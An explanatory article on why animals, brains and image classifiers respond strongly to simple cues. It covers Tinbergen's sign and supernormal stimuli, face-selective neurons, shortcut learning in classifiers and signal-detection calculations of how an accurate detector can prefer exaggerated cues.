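# Perceptual shortcuts: why animals, brains and machines respond so strongly to simple cues such as faces and eyes

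## What it means to respond to a cue

Animals, brains and machines all have to pick out certain things, such as food, predators or faces, from everything else they sense. Many do this by responding to one or two features that usually accompany the thing, such as a red spot on a parent's bill or a dark eye against lighter skin. These responses tend to work well in ordinary surroundings but can fail badly in unusual ones. Researchers in animal behaviour, neuroscience and machine vision have studied them, largely under different names.

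Many people see a startled face in a North American wall socket, which has two upright slots side by side and a rounded hole below them. Psychologists call the object itself the distal stimulus and the pattern it produces at a sensor, in this case the pattern of light at the eye, the proximal stimulus. The visual system uses only some features of that pattern, perhaps two dark marks level with each other and a third beneath. The patterns from a socket and a face differ in colour, outline and texture, but they share a few features, and those are enough to give the impression of a face.

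Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, isolated the face-like features by pairing photographs. They matched each of 32 objects in which people see a face with a second object of the same kind, as similar as possible, in which people do not. Twenty raters scored how easily they could see a face, from 0 to 10. The average score was 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for objects with illusory faces and 0.70 for the matched objects. The kind of object cannot explain the gap between the two object scores, because it was the same within each pair.

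Another system may use other features of the same picture. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, worked with 4,536 photographs of things in which people see faces. RetinaFace, a program that finds faces in photographs, reported a face in about 1 percent of the face-like regions. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two programs that answer questions about pictures, had to choose between a human face, an animal face, a cartoon face, an alien face and none of these. They chose "human" for roughly half of the regions that people had read as something else. (Both are small, openly available models, well behind the leading systems of 2026.)

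The *target category* is the kind of thing a system is supposed to detect, such as human faces for RetinaFace or predators for a small bird's alarm response. Engineers can specify the target for a machine, but biologists have to infer an animal's target from how the response benefits the animal. A *cue* is a measurable feature of the input that is more common when the target is present. Two dark marks side by side are a cue to a face because most faces have them and most patches of wall do not. A *proxy* is a cue that a system treats as a stand-in for the target category. Which features are cues depends on the surroundings, but which cues become proxies also depends on the system, since it may ignore an excellent cue and rely on a poor one.

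*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) cites the example of a program for detecting cancer in photographs that scored well on its tests by responding to rulers. Dermatologists had put a ruler in the picture when they already suspected cancer. The ruler was therefore a real cue to cancer in those photographs, but it was useless for diagnosing patients whom no dermatologist had yet examined.

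### Classifiers and their errors

That program was a *classifier*, a mechanism that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list, such as face or no face. Most image classifiers are *neural networks*, programs made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and passes a number computed from the total to the next layer. The first layer receives the picture's brightness values, and the last produces a score for each category.

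*Training* sets the weights. The builders supply many pictures with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. Because the procedure uses only the pictures and answers, any feature that reduces errors can become a proxy, whether or not the builders had it in mind. Researchers call the resulting rule a shortcut if it works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change.

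A *false positive*, or false alarm, is reporting the target when it is absent. A *false negative*, or miss, is failing to report it when it is present. Whether an answer is an error depends on the target category. Answering "face" for the socket is a false positive if the task is to find people, but correct if the task is to find things that look like faces.

A face detector's responses also depend on the pictures used to train it. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) gave RetinaFace further training on photographs of animal faces, none of which included illusory faces. After this training, one version of the program found illusory faces in objects more accurately, with its average precision, a standard detection score, rising from 9.8 to 16.7 percent. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a detector general enough to cover many species will also accept more things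 that are not faces.

### Measuring how good a cue is

Some cues separate the target from everything else better than others do. The usual measure is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = (average value with the target − average value without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual measurements scatter around their average. Lecture slides from NYU describe the fraction as signal divided by noise, which explains the name.

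Suppose that a simple face detector measures how much darker two neighbouring patches are than their surroundings. Regions with a face average 30 on its scale and regions without one average 10, both with a standard deviation of 10. Then d′ is (30 − 10) / 10 = 2. The detector also needs a threshold to turn the measurement into a yes or a no. If the values follow a bell curve and the threshold is midway between the averages, at 20, the detector catches 84 percent of the faces and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of the other regions, as a worked example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows for a d′ of 2. With the threshold at 10, it catches 98 percent of the faces but raises false alarms on half of the other regions.

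The second detector makes many more false alarms, but d′ is still 2 because the formula doesn't include the threshold. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of two equally good radiologists who can take the same information from the same scan but give different answers, because one fears missing a tumour and the other fears causing needless surgery.

The rarity of faces also affects how often a detection is correct. If only 10 regions in 1,000 contain a face, the midway threshold produces about 8 correct detections and nearly 160 false alarms. A detector with a respectable d′ can therefore be wrong most of the times it reports a face.

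Neuroscientists apply the same measure to brain cells. In *Precedence of the Eye Region in Neural Processing of Faces*, Issa and DiCarlo (2012) recorded brain activity in macaque monkeys. They subtracted the average response to bodies, objects and places from the average response to faces, then divided the difference by the spread of the responses. A high value means that the activity distinguishes faces from the other pictures in the test, but it does not identify which feature of the faces causes the difference.

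### Sufficient, dominant, stronger than the real thing

"This cell responds to eyes" can mean at least three things, and each of them needs its own experiment.

Responding to a cue can mean that the cue is *sufficient*, so that it produces the response even when most of the rest of the target is missing. To test this, researchers show the cue alone. Carter and colleagues did this with networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, including aeroplane, ship and bird. They blanked out pixels step by step, each time choosing the ones whose removal least reduced the network's confidence, until 5 percent of the picture remained. One network, ResNet18, correctly classified 94.8 percent of these remnants, compared with 95.2 percent of the full pictures, and was on average slightly more confident about the remnants. Four people who tried the same task on a sample of the remnants averaged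 19 percent correct.

Responding to a cue can mean that the cue is *dominant*, so that removing it abolishes the response even when the rest of the target is still present. Issa and DiCarlo found that, at face-selective sites in the monkey brain, an eye inside an outline drew nearly as strong a response as a whole face, while a face missing only that eye drew a very weak early response.

Responding to a cue can also mean that an altered form of the cue produces *more response than the real thing*. Researchers test this by exaggerating the cue and comparing the response with that to the natural target, as the zoologist Niko Tinbergen did with models of gulls' bills. *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?* (2012) describes a case in monkeys. When the monkeys saw a face-like collage whose patches changed brightness at random, the response in half of the cells ranged from nothing to more than a real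 face produced. Such a result need not be a malfunction, because a detector that uses likelihood ratios (how many times more often a value occurs with the target than without it) can also respond most to values beyond the natural range.

None of these findings implies another, as a few imaginary detectors make plain.

- One detector fires at a pair of eyes or at a mouth. Either cue is sufficient. Neither is dominant, because the other will still set the detector off.
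- Another fires only when eyes and mouth occur together. Both cues are dominant and neither is sufficient.
- Another gives one point each for eyes, nose and mouth and fires above 1.5 points. A mouth alone scores 1 and a face without a mouth scores 2, so the mouth is neither sufficient nor dominant. Yet if a mouth of double contrast earns 2 points, a face with such a mouth scores 4, and an ordinary face only 3.
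- An on-off switch that one cue controls makes that cue sufficient and dominant, and no exaggeration can increase the response, which comes in only one size.

Carter and colleagues' experiment shows that the 5 percent of each picture they kept was enough to produce the right answer. It doesn't show that this 5 percent was necessary, because the other 95 percent might have produced the right answer as well.

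Whether a cue is sufficient also depends on the system. A second ResNet18, with the same design but trained separately, was 26 percent accurate when it classified remnants chosen for the first. Sufficiency also depends on which response is measured. In Paras and Webster's (2013) *Stimulus requirements for face perception*, a pair of dark spots made a random pattern look face-like but did not produce the N170, an electrical brain response typical of real faces. In another experiment, people looked for faces in symmetrical random patterns and marked eyes in 95 percent of the faces they found, a nose in 69 percent and a mouth in 65 percent. These percentages record what people saw, but they don't show that eyes were the dominant cue, because the experiment didn't test the patterns with the eyes removed.

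A response to a cue means little unless it is compared with the response to a blank. Chen and colleagues cut each face-like region into 64 tiles and shuffled them, and they also replaced each region with a plain patch of its average colour. LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 59 percent of the intact regions, 25 percent of the shuffled ones and none of the plain patches, so its answer did depend on the arrangement. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for 51 percent of the intact regions, 59 percent of the shuffled ones and every plain patch, and it gave the same answer when given no picture. Testing Qwen2-VL on the intact regions alone would have suggested that it was detecting faces. Its answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the categories were given only as names, without descriptions containing the word "face", it answered "human" for none of the plain patches.

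### Accurate and brittle at once

A system is *brittle* if it is highly accurate on ordinary inputs but fails when they change in ways that don't affect the target category. For example, a classifier that recognises ships in sharp images but misses them in blurred ones is brittle.

The imaginary face detector with a d′ of 2 catches 84 percent of ordinary faces. If a pale visor covers a person's eyes and lowers the average reading from 30 to 10, the detector catches only 16 percent of such faces. Yet if one face in a hundred wears a visor, the overall hit rate falls only from about 84 to about 83.5 percent, a difference that an ordinary test would hardly detect. If two dark spots painted on a pale wall produce an average reading of 30, the detector reports a face 84 percent of the time. In both cases the measurement and the threshold work exactly as before, but the cue and the target no longer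 occur together. A d′ calculated from ordinary pictures doesn't show how often that will happen elsewhere.

Carter and colleagues' networks, which were small by present standards, behaved in this way. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95 percent on ordinary pictures to 75 percent on copies with added noise, blur and similar damage. This drop shows that the network is brittle, but it is weaker evidence of why, because such damage also destroys information that would help any viewer. A change in training gives a better hint about the cause. When Carter and colleagues blanked out a random fifth of the pixels in every picture, in both training and testing, the network needed more of each picture to reach a confident answer. Its accuracy rose to 80 percent on the damaged copies and fell by one percentage point on the ordinary pictures.

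## Sign stimuli and supernormal stimuli in animals

Zoologists found equally narrow responses in animals decades before anyone trained an image classifier. In the 1930s and 1940s, Niko Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz showed animals crude models of mates, rivals, parents and predators, changing one feature at a time. Many of the models didn't look like animals to people, but fish still attacked them and chicks still begged from them.

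### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour is always a reaction to only a few parts of a situation, which he called *sign stimuli*. A pike will hunt a shiny silver object pulled through the water, and a gull will sit on rounded objects of many sizes and colours as if they were eggs. A sign stimulus is therefore a proxy for something such as prey or an egg, but the term covers only innate responses.

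Different sign stimuli from the same partner can trigger different responses in an animal. A female three-spined stickleback, a small fish, follows a red-bellied male to his nest by sight. Once inside, she lays her eggs only after he has nudged her repeatedly with his snout. If an experimenter removes the male and nudges her with a trembling glass rod, she lays just as well. Tinbergen concluded that each response has its own mechanism in the nervous system, the *innate releasing mechanism*, which starts the behaviour in response to the right sign stimuli. He inferred this mechanism from behaviour and did not locate it in the brain.

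An animal may respond to only a few features of an object even when it can see the others. Male grayling butterflies chase paper butterflies of any colour, but the same males strongly prefer yellow and blue when they look for food. Tinbergen had thought for a long time that they were colour-blind.

A sign stimulus can also be a relation between parts. Tinbergen and a colleague showed nestling thrushes a dummy parent with two "heads", one 1 cm across and the other 3 cm. The nestlings begged mainly from the small head when the body was 4 cm, and they begged from the large head when the body was 8 cm. Similarly, red on a stickleback's belly provokes much more fighting than red on its back.

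Tinbergen thought that many learned responses, unlike innate ones, depend on the whole situation, down to small details. His best evidence came from a cichlid fish that the zoologist Alfred Seitz had studied. Normal males fought crude dummies but courted only live females. A male that grew up alone fought the same dummies but would also court a silvery ball. Experience had apparently made courtship more selective without changing fighting. Tinbergen admitted that the evidence was scanty, and learning does not always broaden the set of cues. Carter and colleagues' image classifiers learned all their responses, yet they could classify a picture from a small remnant of it.

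### The movement that follows

A *fixed action pattern* is a movement that a sign stimulus sets off. It has nearly the same form every time and, once started, runs to completion. Dewey (2007) gives the example of a greylag goose retrieving an egg that has rolled out of the nest, a behavior Lorenz and Tinbergen described in 1938. Lorenz found that a gigantic egg also set off the movement.

The word "fixed" refers to the form of the movement, not its strength. Tinbergen pointed out that most of these responses vary in intensity. Some stimuli change an animal's general readiness instead of producing one particular movement. When a herring gull gives the alarm call, some neighbours fly up in a panic, others walk to a lookout, and others only stretch their necks.

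The effects of several sign stimuli usually add up, which Tinbergen called *heterogeneous summation*. A male grayling butterfly is most likely to chase a model of a female that is dark, close and fluttering. Males rarely chase a white model that glides, but Tinbergen could increase the number of chases equally well by painting the model dark or by making it flutter.

Because the effects of cues add up, it is hard to show that one cue is dominant. Suppose that a female stickleback follows a male when her total reaches 4 points, and that his red belly is worth 3, his zigzag dance 3, and her own readiness to mate 2. The total is 8 with the red and 5 without it, so she follows either way. If her readiness falls to 0, the totals are 6 and 3, so she follows only if she sees the red. An earlier researcher had seen females follow males under red light, which hid the red belly, and had concluded that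 the colour had no effect. Tinbergen compared this to concluding that gulls don't need two legs because he had seen a one-legged gull live successfully for years.

The English robin is a rare clear case in which one cue, the color red, is enough to trigger an attack and matters more than the rest of the bird. The ornithologist David Lack found that robins holding a territory attacked a loose tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

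### Gull chicks and the red patch

A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1937 the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one of them with the red patch painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks from an incubator had the same preference.

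The red patch clearly increased pecking, but it was not dominant, since a head without one still received 26 pecks. Textbooks have sometimes overstated its role. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* states that Tinbergen's models showed that the red dot was necessary for pecking.

In his own experiment, Tinbergen showed chicks model heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours, and the chicks pecked most at a black patch. He blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched model most often and the chicks might have tired of it. He then adjusted the figures so that red came first. He explained the adjustment in 1948, but his books of 1951 and 1953 presented the data as if unmodified, according to an article on the website *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. Writing later in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, he told Dutch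 readers simply that begging chicks tend to peck at all red objects.

The original data sheets and models stayed in Leiden when Tinbergen left for Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate noticed the sheets did not match the publications, and that students on his course suggested repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues used replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, red was not the chicks' favourite and their interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the other models stayed the same. Tinbergen had guessed the result correctly, but he should not have reported it as if he had carried out the experiment.

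### The striped rod

A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one. The best-known example comes from Tinbergen and Perdeck's 1950 experiments on herring gull chicks. They altered model heads one feature at a time, but the most effective stimulus they found was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near the tip.

They did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related gull on an island in the Bristol Channel. She gave 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, 30 seconds with each model. The chicks pecked 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head.

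In a second experiment she gave head models one feature of the rod at a time.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the plain head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.4 | – |
| Head with a thinner bill | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Head with a longer bill | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Head with the rod's red colour | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Head with three white stripes | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 | 10.5 |

The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.5, as heterogeneous summation predicts. The stripes produced the largest gain, and the only one that was statistically reliable by itself, although a parent's bill has no stripes.

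The size of the effect varied a good deal between experiments. When Ross-Smith used models that each lacked just one of the rod's features, the chicks pecked 22.0 times at the rod and 20.1 times at the plain head, a difference that could easily be chance. She suggests that seeing so many attractive models made the chicks peck more in general.

These experiments show that the rod is sufficient to elicit pecking, since chicks peck at it without any head. It can also draw more pecks than a card model of a head, but this is a weaker result than if it had drawn more pecks than a live parent. It is uncertain whether the chicks treated the rod as a bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it resembled the bill as a crouching hatchling sees it from below, with the red patch appearing as a thin line. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the underside of the head, which drew only 16.2 pecks,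 no more than the ordinary profile.

Ross-Smith suggests instead that the rod looks like food. Worms and small fish can be long, thin, reddish and ringed. Earlier researchers had also noticed that chicks give peeping calls at model heads but are fairly quiet at rods, even while pecking hard. Ross-Smith's chicks tended to choose food that was thin, red or striped, though she could not rule out that this preference is an accident of how their nervous system works. If chicks do mistake the rod for food, it should be compared with a natural stimulus such as a worm, and nobody has shown that chicks respond more strongly to the rod than to a worm.

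### Oversized eggs

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, made about 200 dummy eggs and swapped them for real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* reports that colour and spots made little difference, but shape and size mattered a great deal. No gull tried to retrieve a flat egg and few wanted a square one, but if the corners were rounded and the egg was big, a gull would try very hard to get it back into the nest.

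A rounded shape is therefore close to being a dominant cue for retrieval. Large size is the supernormal stimulus, and Ross-Smith lists similar findings in oystercatchers and greylag geese. The dummies were also enough to trigger retrieval, even though they contained no chick.

Which cue matters depends on the response. In earlier experiments, Tinbergen had found that gulls sat equally readily on blue, yellow, black and white eggs but threw red objects out of the nest. A gull with a red wooden egg of normal shape repeatedly began to sit down, then pecked at the egg instead. Once it settled, it could no longer see the colour and stayed on the egg.

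### Red bellies and swollen ones

In spring the male stickleback's throat and belly turn red. Tinbergen made two series of models, one red underneath and the other silver and dark green, like a fish that isn't breeding. He put them into more than 20 occupied territories, and the males attacked the red ones much more intensely. Females followed only the red models. A crude model worked well if it had a red underside, but a model without red had little effect even when its shape was highly realistic. A male that had grown up alone responded in the same way to the first models he saw. These results support sufficiency, and for the males' attacks they come close to supporting dominance.

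Later experiments did not always find that red makes male sticklebacks more aggressive. Herz, Peeke and Wyers (1969), in *Waning of the aggressive response to male models in the three-spined stickleback*, showed males wooden models for two minutes a day over 12 days. The amount of red did not significantly affect how much the males bit the models, and biting fell sharply over time. *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression* (1982) found that males on the whole bit a dummy without red more than one with it, whether they saw the two together or one after the other, though individual males differed widely.

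One possible reason is that red both provokes and frightens. In Tinbergen's account, a red model drew attacks from a male on his own territory but made a male elsewhere flee, and a red model in an empty territory kept neighbours out. *Variation in female aggression in 2 three-spined stickleback populations* reports that redder males have repeatedly proved more aggressive, so a male has good reason to be wary of them. Red could therefore either raise or lower the number of bites. The red belly still appears to influence rivals, but the textbook claim that a male automatically attacks anything red is too simple.

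The swollen belly of a female full of eggs has a similar effect on courting males. Males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more strongly than a real dead female with a flat one. They also courted other males whose bellies were swollen because Tinbergen had overfed them. The swelling was sufficient to trigger courtship and mattered more than the rest of the female's shape, but it was not dominant, because males also courted the flat-bellied female to some extent. The comparison does not show that the dummy was supernormal, because it did not include a live female with a naturally swollen belly.

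### Cuckoos and sensory traps

Other animals can exploit these responses. A common cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the hosts feed the chick, often until it is much bigger than they are. A single cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest calls like a whole brood of warblers, so the hosts bring more food.

Ross-Smith describes the cuckoo's large, colourful mouth and intense calls as a natural example of supernormal stimuli, but she also cites Noble and colleagues (1999), who dispute this. The call may not be supernormal either. It would be supernormal only if the host parents worked harder for the cuckoo than for a full brood of their own. If they bring the same amount of food, they are responding normally to a normal amount of begging. In either case, the begging is enough to make them feed a chick of the wrong species.

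A *sensory trap* is a signal that works by imitating something the receiver already responds to for another reason. Biologists mainly use the idea to explain mate choice. Females of several fish species are attracted to red males, even in some species whose own males are not red. Red also marks foods rich in carotenoids, pigments that animals need but cannot make. A male that happened to turn red could benefit from an attraction that had evolved for feeding. Similarly, some male bowerbirds decorate their courtship structures with objects the colour of common foods.

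A preference can be older than the signal it favors without being a trap of this kind. Male *Physalaemus pustulosus* frogs add an extra sound to the end of their mating call. Females of a related species prefer calls with this sound, although their own males never make it. This suggests that the preference is older than the sound, but it does not show that the sound imitates anything. Ross-Smith therefore separates two explanations: the preference may have evolved for another use, such as finding food, or it may be a side effect of how the senses work. Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated cues through training, an effect called peak shift.

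### When following the cue pays

An animal that follows a cue will sometimes be wrong, but it can still come out ahead. Let p be the probability that the target is present when the cue is, B the benefit of responding to the target, and C the cost of responding when it is absent. Responding pays on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

For a gull chick, B is a meal and C is a wasted peck. Even if only one red object in ten were a parent's bill, pecking at them all would benefit the chick as long as a meal was worth more than nine wasted pecks. The odds in a nest are much better, because striped rods are rare and the parent comes often. The chick's innate preference also matters only for a short time. Ross-Smith describes a black-headed gull chick that grew up with kittiwakes, another species of gull, and within three days had the pecking preferences of a kittiwake chick.

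*Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill* found that natural differences in the size of the spot strongly affected how intensely chicks begged. The spot's size and colour partly reflect an adult gull's diet and health, so chicks that adjust their begging to the spot may be responding to their parent's condition.

A mistake harms a reed warbler far more. Suppose a cuckoo occupies 5 nests in 100, a pair that feeds its own brood raises three surviving young, and feeding a cuckoo loses the pair the equivalent of one. A pair that feeds whatever begs then raises an average of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 young per nest and loses only 0.05 to cuckoos. A pair that refused to feed suspicious chicks would avoid that loss, but it would lose 0.285 if it wrongly rejected one in ten of its own broods. Feeding every chick is therefore the better rule until cuckoos become much more common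 or the pair can recognise them more reliably. Holen and colleagues (2001) reached a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which a parasite's begging has to stay below a certain intensity, because hosts could otherwise use the excess to identify it.

A mating preference can benefit females even if it began as a sensory trap. For example, a male bowerbird that builds an impressive structure may also be healthy, in which case females that prefer such structures get better mates.

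### Is a sweet drink a supernormal stimulus?

Popular accounts extend the idea to people. In *Waistland* (2007), the psychologist Deirdre Barrett treats junk food as an exaggerated version of what humans evolved to seek. Sugary drinks are a good test because people clearly like them and can drink too much of them.

A giant plaster egg has the size and shape that a gull responds to but no chick inside, whereas a sugary drink tastes of sugar and contains it. If the target of our liking for sweetness is digestible energy, the drink is a true positive. But the target has become less valuable for many people, because energy is no longer scarce for them as it often was for our ancestors.

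Energy is a more plausible target for the sweetness cue than ripe fruit, because people have eaten honey for a very long time and honey offers little besides sugar. If the target were ripe fruit, with its vitamins and fibre, a sugary drink would provide the cue without the target.

The drink isn't unusually sweet either. A typical cola is about 11 percent sugar, compared with roughly 16 percent for grapes and 80 percent for honey. If people consume more cola than grapes, it may be because cola is cold, fizzy, cheap and quick to swallow. To show that it is supernormal, an experimenter would have to match the sugar content and find that people still wanted the drink more than the natural food.

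An artificially sweetened drink is closer to the plaster egg, because it tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Sweetness is therefore enough to make people drink it, but the drink would be supernormal only if people responded to it more strongly than to sugar. Ordinary cola is better described as supplying more of what the response to sweetness evolved for.

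## Why an accurate detector can prefer an exaggerated cue

A detector that makes as few errors as possible on natural inputs can still respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue than to the real thing. It has to separate the target from everything else, and the cue value that does this best is often more extreme than the target's most typical value. A gull chick that pecks more at a striped rod than at a model of its parent's head therefore does not necessarily have a faulty detector.

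### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a detector measures a feature of a picture to decide whether it shows a face. If half of the pictures show faces and both kinds of error are equally bad, the detector makes the fewest errors by answering "face" whenever the likelihood ratio of the measured value is above 1, meaning the value occurs more often in pictures of faces than in other pictures. When faces are rarer or false alarms are worse than misses, it should still use the ratio but with a higher threshold, as Michael Landy shows in a handbook chapter on signal detection theory.

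Most detectors measure several features. Suppose that these are independent, meaning that within each group, faces and non-faces, the value of one feature gives no information about the others. The likelihood ratios of the features then multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the detector can score each feature by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio and add the scores. A total above 0 favours "face" and a total below 0 favours "no face".

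The score has a simple form if the feature follows a bell curve. Let m₁ be its average in faces, m₀ its average elsewhere, and s its standard deviation, which is the same in both. The height of a bell curve at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²), so the logarithm of the ratio between the two heights is

score = [(x − m₀)² − (x − m₁)²] / 2s²

Multiplying out the squares gives x² once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. This leaves

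score = (m₁ − m₀) / s² × [x − (m₁ + m₀) / 2]

The first factor is the feature's weight, which is large if the averages are far apart and the values vary little. The second is how far x is above the midpoint between the averages. Each extra unit of x adds the same amount to the score, even when x is already far beyond the average face.

### One strong cue among weak ones

A face detector might measure an eye feature that averages 2 in faces and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature's weight is then 2 / 0.25 = 8, and its midpoint is 1. The detector might also measure twenty other features, such as parts of the nose, mouth and outline. Each of these averages 0.2 in faces and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1, so its weight is only 0.2 and its midpoint is 0.1.

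A typical face scores 8 × (2 − 1) = 8 for its eye and 20 × 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4 for everything else.

| Picture | Eye feature | Each other feature | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical face | 2 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| Eye with nothing else | 2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Face with the eye feature at 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −7.6 |
| Exaggerated eye with nothing else | 3 | 0 | 15.6 |
| Typical non-face | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |

The eye is a sufficient cue, because it produces a clearly positive score without the rest of the face. It is also a dominant cue, because the rest of the face can't make up for its absence. An exaggerated eye alone scores nearly twice as high as a complete face, which makes it a supernormal stimulus if the response grows with the score.

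The detector uses the other twenty features, but they help very little. If half of the pictures show faces, it is right 98.0 percent of the time with all 21 features, 97.7 percent with the eye feature alone, and only 67 percent with the other twenty alone. Faces whose eye feature is as low as 0 would cause errors, but only about 3 faces in 100,000 are like that unless something such as dark glasses makes them common.

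The exaggerated eye scores so highly because larger eye values become rare much faster among non-faces than among faces. A value of 3 is about seven times rarer than a value of 2 among faces, but about 22,000 times rarer among non-faces. Going from 2 to 3 therefore makes the eye less typical of a face but much stronger evidence for one. A detector would respond most at 2 if it measured only how closely a picture resembled the average face, not how strong the evidence for a face was.

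Whether anyone could observe this preference depends on how the detector turns its score into a response. A score of 8.4 means the measurements are about 4,400 times more likely to come from a face, and a score of 15.6 means about 6 million times. If the detector reported the probability of a face, both answers would round to 100 percent, but if a chick pecked in proportion to the score, it would peck almost twice as much at the exaggerated eye. An accurate detector could respond in either way, so the calculation shows only that it can prefer the exaggerated cue.

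The calculation also assumes that the features are independent. Two eyes in the same face usually have similar contrast, so the second adds little information. A detector that counted both eyes in full would give a typical pair a score of 16 instead of about 8, and exaggerating both would raise the score twice as fast.

### When exaggeration stops working

The score rises in a straight line only because the feature varies equally in faces and elsewhere. Suppose that the detector uses the eye feature alone, and that its standard deviation is still 0.5 in faces but 1 elsewhere. The x² terms no longer cancel, and the score becomes

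score = ln 2 − 2(x − 2)² + x² / 2

The ln 2, about 0.69, is there because the narrower bell curve is twice as tall at its centre.

| Eye feature | Score with equal spreads | Score with a wider spread elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | −7.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.67 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 32.0 | −4.8 |

Some exaggeration still raises the score, which peaks at an eye signal of about 2.67, a third above the average for faces. Above about 4.16, the score is negative. Signals that strong are rare everywhere but even rarer in faces than in other things, so they are evidence against a face. In photographs, for instance, a spot much darker than any eye is more likely to be a hole or a shadow.

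The opposite happens if the feature varies more in the target than elsewhere. Landy gives an example in which the spread is three times as large when the signal is present. The score then rises more and more steeply at high values. But very low values also become evidence for the signal, so the best rule is to answer "yes" at both ends of the scale.

A detector can't easily learn which of these situations it is in. In the example with unequal spreads, an eye value above 4 occurs in about 3 in 100,000 pictures of either kind, so a few thousand training pictures would probably contain none. A detector that wrongly assumed equal spreads would give such values its highest scores, and its errors on ordinary pictures would hardly reveal the mistake. An animal is in a similar position if nothing in its surroundings looks like a giant egg or a striped rod.

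### Thousands of weak cues

A detector can also be accurate without any strong cue. Suppose it measures 10,000 independent features, each averaging 0.02 in faces and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is nearly useless. Its weight is 0.02 and its average in faces is 0.01 above the midpoint, so it adds only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to a typical face's score. Together, the features give a typical face a score of 2 and a typical non-face a score of −2. The combined d′ is 2, so the detector is right 84 percent of the time.

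No single feature in this detector is sufficient or dominant, and removing any one makes no noticeable difference. But adding 0.1 to every feature of a typical non-face raises its score by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 20, from −2 to 18. That is nine times the score of a typical face, although each feature has changed by only a tenth of its normal spread. Adding slightly more than 0.01 to each feature is enough to raise the score above 0.

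These changes work because they all shift the total in the same direction. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the changes would mostly cancel and the total would typically shift by about 0.2. Testing the detector with random noise could therefore make it seem very stable.

Small changes to every feature have little effect on the detector with the strong eye cue. Adding 0.1 to all 21 features raises a typical non-face's score only from −8.4 to −7.2. Fooling this detector requires a large change, but only to the eye feature.

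Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a classifier that has to choose between these two kinds of evidence in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, one feature agrees with the right answer 95 percent of the time, and small shifts can't reverse it. Many other features are each barely related to the answer, but their average gives the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. If an adversary shifts every feature by twice a weak feature's average value, the weak features look as if they came from the wrong category, and a classifier that relies on them alone is right less than 1 percent of the time.

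Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their model, any classifier that is at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19 percent accurate against the adversary. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate in both cases. More training data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the features themselves. The proof covers only this artificial set of features, though Tsipras and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation of why tiny computed changes can mislead trained image classifiers.

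### Peak shift

In peak shift, an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from a similar unrewarded one. It then responds most to a third stimulus, which differs from the unrewarded one in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more.

*A step to the left and a jump to the right* describes the classic demonstration, Hanson's 1959 experiment with pigeons. Hanson rewarded the birds for pecking a key when it was lit with green light of 550 nanometres. Each of four groups also saw an unrewarded light, of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, while a control group saw only the rewarded one. He then tested all the birds with a range of wavelengths. The control birds pecked most at 550, but the others pecked most at shorter wavelengths. This shift was larger when the unrewarded light had been closer to 550.

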